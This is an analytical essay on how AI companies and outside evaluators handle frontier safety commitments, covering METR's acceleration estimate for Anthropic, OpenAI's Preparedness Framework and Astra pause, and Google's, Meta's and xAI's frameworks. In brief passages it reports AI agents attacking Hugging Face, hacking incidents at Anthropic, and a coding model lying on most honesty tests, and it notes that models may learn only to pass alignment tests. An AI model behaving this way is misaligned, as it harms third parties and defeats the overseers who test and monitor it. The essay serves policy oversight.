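METR looked much more closely at how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

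METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
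| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which easily meets the requirement in Anthropic's threshold that AI cause a substantial part of it. But the threshold also requires a doubling of speed, and some estimates are below that while others are above it, so even an evaluator with unusual access could not tell from them whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

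In its August Risk Report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. The public statement was defensible, but it left out the doubt that readers most needed to know about.

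Readers could not check METR's main conclusions either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern for a company worried about a race, but the same reason could also be used to withhold information that is merely embarrassing. METR was free to give its broad conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers had to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement as long as METR is independent.

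The missing material included forecasts for future models. Five days later, Anthropic relied on its expectations for future models when it declared that it had met the threshold, so outsiders could not examine the basis for that decision.

Zinner traces the declaration through three versions of Anthropic's stock market filing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and on 10 November it said that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The prospect of liability to investors may have produced a plainer statement than the safety policy did.

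### Embedded evaluators at work

Anthropic has gradually given METR more access and more freedom to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and let the company edit METR's summary. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's.

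| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal Risk Report | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact anything non-public, and removed most of the key evidence |
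| Embedded team, announced in October | Company laptops, offices and internal tools | No veto, and redactions only in set categories |

The embedded team has six members. Сизов (2026) quotes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic may redact material such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The permitted categories give Anthropic a narrower right than it had over the November assessment, on which work had begun two months before the announcement. A report written entirely under the new terms would be a better test of them.

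Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

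He published this in September, before METR published two reviews criticising the August Risk Report. Those reviews show that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic, but his point about authority still seems right. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, although it had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

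Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and with Accenture, a consulting firm it pays. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better, and that no standards for such work exist yet.

Even a fully independent evaluator would lack good ways to measure safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model that does well on an alignment test may only have learnt to do well on such tests. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests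 as well as access.

Evaluators are better placed to check what a company does, such as whether it monitors its agents as it claims to. The prospect of outside scrutiny can also help by itself. Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident because it was collecting transcripts for METR, before METR had read them.

### How to measure belief in a safety policy

Evaluators study the risk and the company's conduct, not whether people expect the company to keep its promises. Central banks can measure such expectations daily from bond prices, because bond investors lose money if they misjudge inflation. Hardly anyone loses money directly by misjudging whether Anthropic would pause, and a bet on a catastrophe is unattractive because the winner may not be able to collect.

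Prediction markets are the obvious substitute, but a price like the near-zero one in Habryka's market combines the chance that a pause will become due with the chance that the company will then keep its word. A price of 5% could mean that a pause is 50% likely to become due and the company 10% likely to comply, or the reverse. In a better market, people would bet on what the company will do if it declares that a model has crossed a named threshold, and all bets would be cancelled if the company never declares this. But few people trade in markets like this, and the company decides whether to make the declaration.

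A company could also borrow at an interest rate that rises if it breaks its promise. In 2019 the Italian energy company Enel sold a bond that would pay an extra 0.25 percentage points of interest if the company missed a target for renewable power. If investors accept a starting rate 0.05 points lower than on an otherwise identical bond, they are treating the chance of a miss as about 20%. An AI company could do the same with a promise to publish reports or meet a security standard. The estimate would be rough, since some investors accept lower interest to support a cause. Somebody independent would also have to decide whether the company had kept its promise.

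Employees know more than investors, and some of them act on what they know. *DW11's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on LessWrong, reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter on pacing AI development. They included OpenAI's chief scientist and several Anthropic co-founders, but no chief executives. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. The letter is good evidence of concern, but a signatory might distrust their own employer, or might trust it and worry about the other companies.

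Resignations such as Coxon's are more convincing because the person gives up more, and Anthropic's ban on using non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns makes it easier for people to explain why they left. But one resignation can't show what the remaining staff think. The number of resignations will also be harder to interpret after the stock market listing, because employees who can sell their shares will have a new reason to leave that is unrelated to safety.

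Independent ratings allow comparisons between companies. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety, and Google DeepMind a C. The grades predate Anthropic's revision. They also cover safety practices in general, so a company could drop one promise, publish more reports and keep the same grade. Ratings based on public evidence also miss what companies don't disclose. OpenAI ranked first on the White House commitments a year before California accused it of ignoring its own policies. A rating based on private evidence would be more useful. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a start, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the same pilot assessment. It examined the risk from AI agents used inside the companies, but did not assess whether the companies would keep their promises.

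Regulators' behaviour is the hardest sign to interpret. California, New York and the European Union all based rules on companies' own frameworks, but they may have done so because they trust the companies or because they had nothing else to use. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework" under its new policy, and California's regulators depend on summaries that developers write themselves. If a regulator gained the staff and legal power to check those summaries, and then chose to check one company's less often than another's, that would be better evidence of trust.

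## How other AI companies have changed their commitments

Williams and Freund feared that rivals would use Anthropic's February 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises, but they also hoped rivals would copy its Risk Reports and Roadmaps. OpenAI and Google had already loosened some of their terms before then, so those changes can't have been responses to the revision.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

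In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never received close to 20%.

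The pledge was hard to check and smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It would then have promised safety research 20 units over four years, or an average of 5 a year. If the company used 500 units in the fourth year, it could give safety research 1% of that total and still keep its promise. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still catch up, but it has not published figures that would let outsiders check.

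OpenAI disbanded the team, and the public learned about the shortfall from former employees and the press. OpenAI never revised the promise the way Anthropic revised its policy.

### The 2025 Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. In it, OpenAI said it would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would stop developing any model whose remaining risk was "critical".

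OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced those rules in April 2025. The old score measured the danger left after safeguards, whereas "High" now describes what a model can do without them. A High model with strong safeguards might have been rated medium under the old rule, so Fortune's (2025) report that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models makes the change sound bigger than it was.

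The new version leaves a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early outside reading, found it better organised and much better on the danger of misaligned models inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI hardly specified how sure it must be that a safeguard works. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the rules cover only dangers that OpenAI has named in advance and can measure. OpenAI had just removed persuasion from those dangers, to be handled through its usage rules instead, and had moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research.

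OpenAI also added a clause that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities in the same area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

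Anthropic had widened its own competitor clause six months earlier. OpenAI's clause is stricter in some ways, since Anthropic's allowed it to act when a rival was only about to pass a threshold and did not require it to stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI may have borrowed the idea from Anthropic, but it gives no source for the clause. In footnotes, it does acknowledge that two of its new internal reports parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy, and it credits Meta's framework for some of its criteria.

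OpenAI published a list of twelve changes with the new version. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out within a day or so that the list was missing one. The first version called for tests on models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, to bring out dangerous abilities. The new version mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what OpenAI might do before releasing a model's weights.

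A dispute over wording followed in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment before such models are used at large scale inside the company. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant the rule only for models that can also act alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Adler and Mowshowitz thought the wording was clear. The text mostly supports them, because it mentions long-range autonomy in the description of the risk but not in the list of required safeguards. When a company writes its own rules and decides how they apply to its products, it can loosen them through interpretation without revising the text.

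### Astra and the Critical threshold

The strictest rule in OpenAI's framework applies to models with Critical abilities. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified good enough safeguards for a Critical model. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

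On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Less than a month earlier, its agents had attacked Hugging Face, though OpenAI said Astra was not involved. On 18 August, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

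*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety. The company also estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

OpenAI declared that a model might have crossed a threshold whose stated consequence was a halt, and did so before it was sure. This is not what one would expect from Karnofsky's argument that thresholds with burdensome consequences discourage honest declarations. The halt was much milder than the wording suggests, though. Some Astra training and testing continued under the strictest security rules, while many other workloads stayed paused until they could meet them. OpenAI had also never published what a Critical standard would require, so it could decide for itself when it had met one, and a company can more easily declare that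 it has reached a threshold when it still controls what follows.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical. The company released the model two days later with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI had expected to update the framework before reaching the Critical level, but it did not. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a rewrite was under way in August. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines and said the company was still working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November, but by early December it does not appear to have published a successor to the 2025 framework.

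Outsiders also can't tell how well staffed the work is. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Google

Google's best-known reversal came in February 2025, when it dropped its promises not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It had made them in 2018, before any frontier safety framework existed, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, notes that Google cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. He also thinks Google's practice had begun to shift by 2021, when it won part of a $1.2 billion contract with Israel.

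Google published the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework on the same day. In the first version, from May 2024, Google had defined dangerous levels of capability and promised to put the framework into operation by early 2025. In the second, it recommended levels of security for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic took a similar position a year later and drew far more criticism, probably because it had originally promised more.

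The third version of Google's framework, in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation and expanded its coverage of models that might resist human control. Five months earlier, OpenAI had dropped persuasion, which is much the same risk as manipulation, from its own framework.

Google has had more trouble over the timing of its safety documents. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, then published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller report at the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and it had called the March release experimental. But the public could already use the model, and if experimental releases were exempt, a company could postpone its report by calling a release experimental.

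A similar argument arose in February 2026 over an update to Deep Think, a Gemini mode for hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors companies' safety policies, reports that Google said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on it. If so, people used a new model for that week with no published evaluation of its own.

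### Meta and xAI

Meta published its framework in February 2025, meeting the deadline that companies had agreed to in Seoul. Meta committed to stop developing any model that could "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes listed in the framework if it could not reduce the risk enough. The word "uniquely" acts partly as a competitor clause. Once another company's model offers the same dangerous help, the commitment no longer applies to Meta's model, even if Meta hasn't revised the framework.

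xAI met the same deadline only with a draft, much of it placeholders, and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date, as the Midas Project pointed out in May, and published a fuller framework in August. This one included an unusually clear rule. A model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, must not be deployed.

A week or so later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. The company's later Grok 4.1 Thinking lied 49% of the time, just under the threshold. xAI may have made a real effort to meet the rule or tuned the model to pass one test, and outsiders can't tell which from the score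 alone. But because the rule was precise, they could at least see that the first release exceeded the threshold.

### What the compliance studies measured

The study that ranked OpenAI first and Apple last on the 2023 White House commitments broke each promise into specific actions and gave credit only for what companies had disclosed. The sixteen companies averaged just over 50%. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with good but secret security would also score zero. OpenAI's high score does not cover the 20% pledge, which was not among the White House commitments.

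Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by December 2025. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have made much of the improvement the researchers wanted by copying one another. Most companies had not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified when they would pause development.

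These percentages can't be compared because the White House study graded companies' reported conduct, while SaferAI graded the quality of their written plans. A company could score well with SaferAI for an excellent framework that it ignored. Both studies give a baseline from before Anthropic's revision, but no later study has repeated either method to show whether the industry has since got worse.

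### Who may change the rules

| Document | Who approves a change | When the public sees it | Record of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | By the day it takes effect | Earlier versions, a change log and stated reasons |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can reverse the decision | No date set | Change log in the 2025 version |
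| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The legal department runs the process, and two boards oversee material changes | Within 30 days after the update | Changes and justifications |

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It keeps this document alongside its voluntary Preparedness Framework, much as Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework beside its own policy. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, the kind of risk OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier, though it calls its approach exploratory. The law seems to have led OpenAI to restore part of what it had dropped.

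Anthropic's procedure is the strictest of the three because its board must approve every change. At OpenAI, the chief executive appoints the members of the safety group and can act without their advice. The board committee can overrule him, but only if it chooses to step in. Google, Meta and xAI publish less about who must approve changes. California's 30-day rule for publishing changes applies to all of them, but only to the frameworks the law covers.

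None of these rules provides for a public draft or comment period. Readers of an AI company's policy typically learn of a change on the day it takes effect or later, whereas Canadians knew almost two years ahead that their inflation agreement was up for renewal. Gallagher would go further and take the drafting away from the companies. She compares them with listed firms, which follow accounting standards written by an independent board that a federal regulator oversees.

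Outsiders were often the first to publicise a change or a breach. Adler found the omission from OpenAI's list, the Midas Project noticed xAI's missed deadline, and former staff revealed the shortage of computing power. Obsolete also reported on Anthropic's "quiet" backpedalling nine months before version 3.0. But Anthropic itself announced its largest change, in version 3.0, and its critics learned most of what they know about that change from the company's text and staff.

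Anthropic was criticised even though it announced its change openly. Gallagher sorts the companies' failures into evading, ignoring and changing rules, and she considers Anthropic's case the most important because current laws don't cover it. She may be right about the law, but critics who punish an announced change as heavily as a concealed breach give companies a reason to conceal. Suppose a company loses 6 units of trust if it announces a looser rule, and 10 if it is caught secretly breaking the old one. Breaking the rule secretly then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 60%. Groups like the Midas Project raise that chance, and critics can also widen the gap between the two penalties by treating concealment as the worse offence.

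### Whether Anthropic's revision spread

Companies copy one another's safety policies. OpenAI acknowledges this in its footnotes, and most of the frameworks derive from Anthropic's first one. Gallagher predicted that if the most safety-conscious company minimised its legal commitments, the rest of the industry would follow. If Anthropic's version 3.0 had that effect, we would expect other companies to have loosened their terms after February 2026. The evidence would be stronger if they also used Anthropic's reasoning.

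No clear case has emerged of another company copying Anthropic's version 3.0. The changes that most resemble it came earlier. Google made its security measures conditional on what other developers do in February 2025, and OpenAI added its competitor clause that April. If either company copied Anthropic, it copied the October 2024 clause. These changes may have made it easier for Anthropic to drop its own promise, since its main rivals had by then reserved the right to respond to competitors.

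The fact that other companies haven't copied Anthropic's revision is weak evidence that it did no harm. Most of them had promised less than Anthropic, so they had less to take back. They can also read an existing rule narrowly, as OpenAI and Google did in February 2026, which leaves no new text to find. A few revisions by other companies would not have proved much about Anthropic's influence either. If each of the eleven other companies with frameworks had a 15% chance of loosening its terms over nine months without any influence from Anthropic, there would be an 83% chance that at least one would do so.

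Someone who sees only the dates of companies' changes can also easily mistake a shared deadline for imitation. Wildeford lists six companies that launched or updated frameworks around the Paris summit of February 2025. They moved together because they had all accepted the same deadline.

The better parts of version 3.0 have not obviously spread either. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in the structured way that Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. OpenAI comes closest in its September guidelines, where it says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That is stricter in one respect, because a Risk Report isn't tied to any stage of training. But OpenAI took the idea of a safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power,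 and was responding to its own models' behaviour, so its position is not good evidence that it followed Anthropic. No other company appears to have published anything like the Roadmap.

What did spread in 2026 was talk of slowing down.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its promise to pause |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical |
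| 14 August | Anthropic reports that its most capable models need no pause if its safeguards are followed |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses its two-week pause |
| September | Amodei calls on companies to slow down |
| October | OpenAI backs pacing through joint action and government measures |
| 30 November | Anthropic discloses its six-week delay |

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the August events a role reversal, since Anthropic had usually been more cautious than OpenAI. OpenAI's pause is evidence against the fear that Anthropic's revision would make rivals less willing to stop. It doesn't show that the revision helped, because OpenAI had written its rule about halting development in April 2025 and had its own urgent reason to act. OpenAI denied that its new safeguards were a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack but conceded that the attack had made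 the work more urgent.

Anthropic's delay in November may have been partly a response to OpenAI's pause in August. A company risks less by stopping once a close competitor has stopped for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold, and this is how firms come to restrain each other in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a common cause would explain the sequence about as well as imitation does. Anthropic had also had hacking incidents, and both companies were under pressure from their own staff. Forlini notes that OpenAI's word "pacing" echoed a public letter that safety experts had signed after the attack.

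OpenAI's support for pacing is also less definite than its pause was. Its October paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, made detailed proposals on cybersecurity but promised proposals on pacing "soon". The open letter on pacing that autumn came from employees, so it doesn't commit Google, Meta or xAI to anything.

If Amodei's account of the "race to the top" were right, companies would have copied more good practices than they have, at least from a company that leads the field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can also set an example from second place, and that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing at the front. OpenAI's August pause fits his first point, since it set an example whether or not OpenAI was ahead.

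Copying could still slowly do harm through the courts. Wildeford explains that judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. A developer that neither promises to pause nor prepares for it looks careless if several others do both, but normal if they have all dropped the promise. An injured person may then find it harder to win a case.

OpenAI's new framework will be better evidence than anything so far of whether the company is imitating Anthropic. OpenAI has now faced the situation for which it wrote its strictest rule, and it knows the drawbacks of even a partial halt. If it removes the instruction to halt development and explains that no company can stop alone, it will have followed both Anthropic's change and Anthropic's reasoning. If it instead publishes the Critical standard that was missing in August, outsiders will for the first time be able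 to check whether a halt ended because the safeguards were ready.
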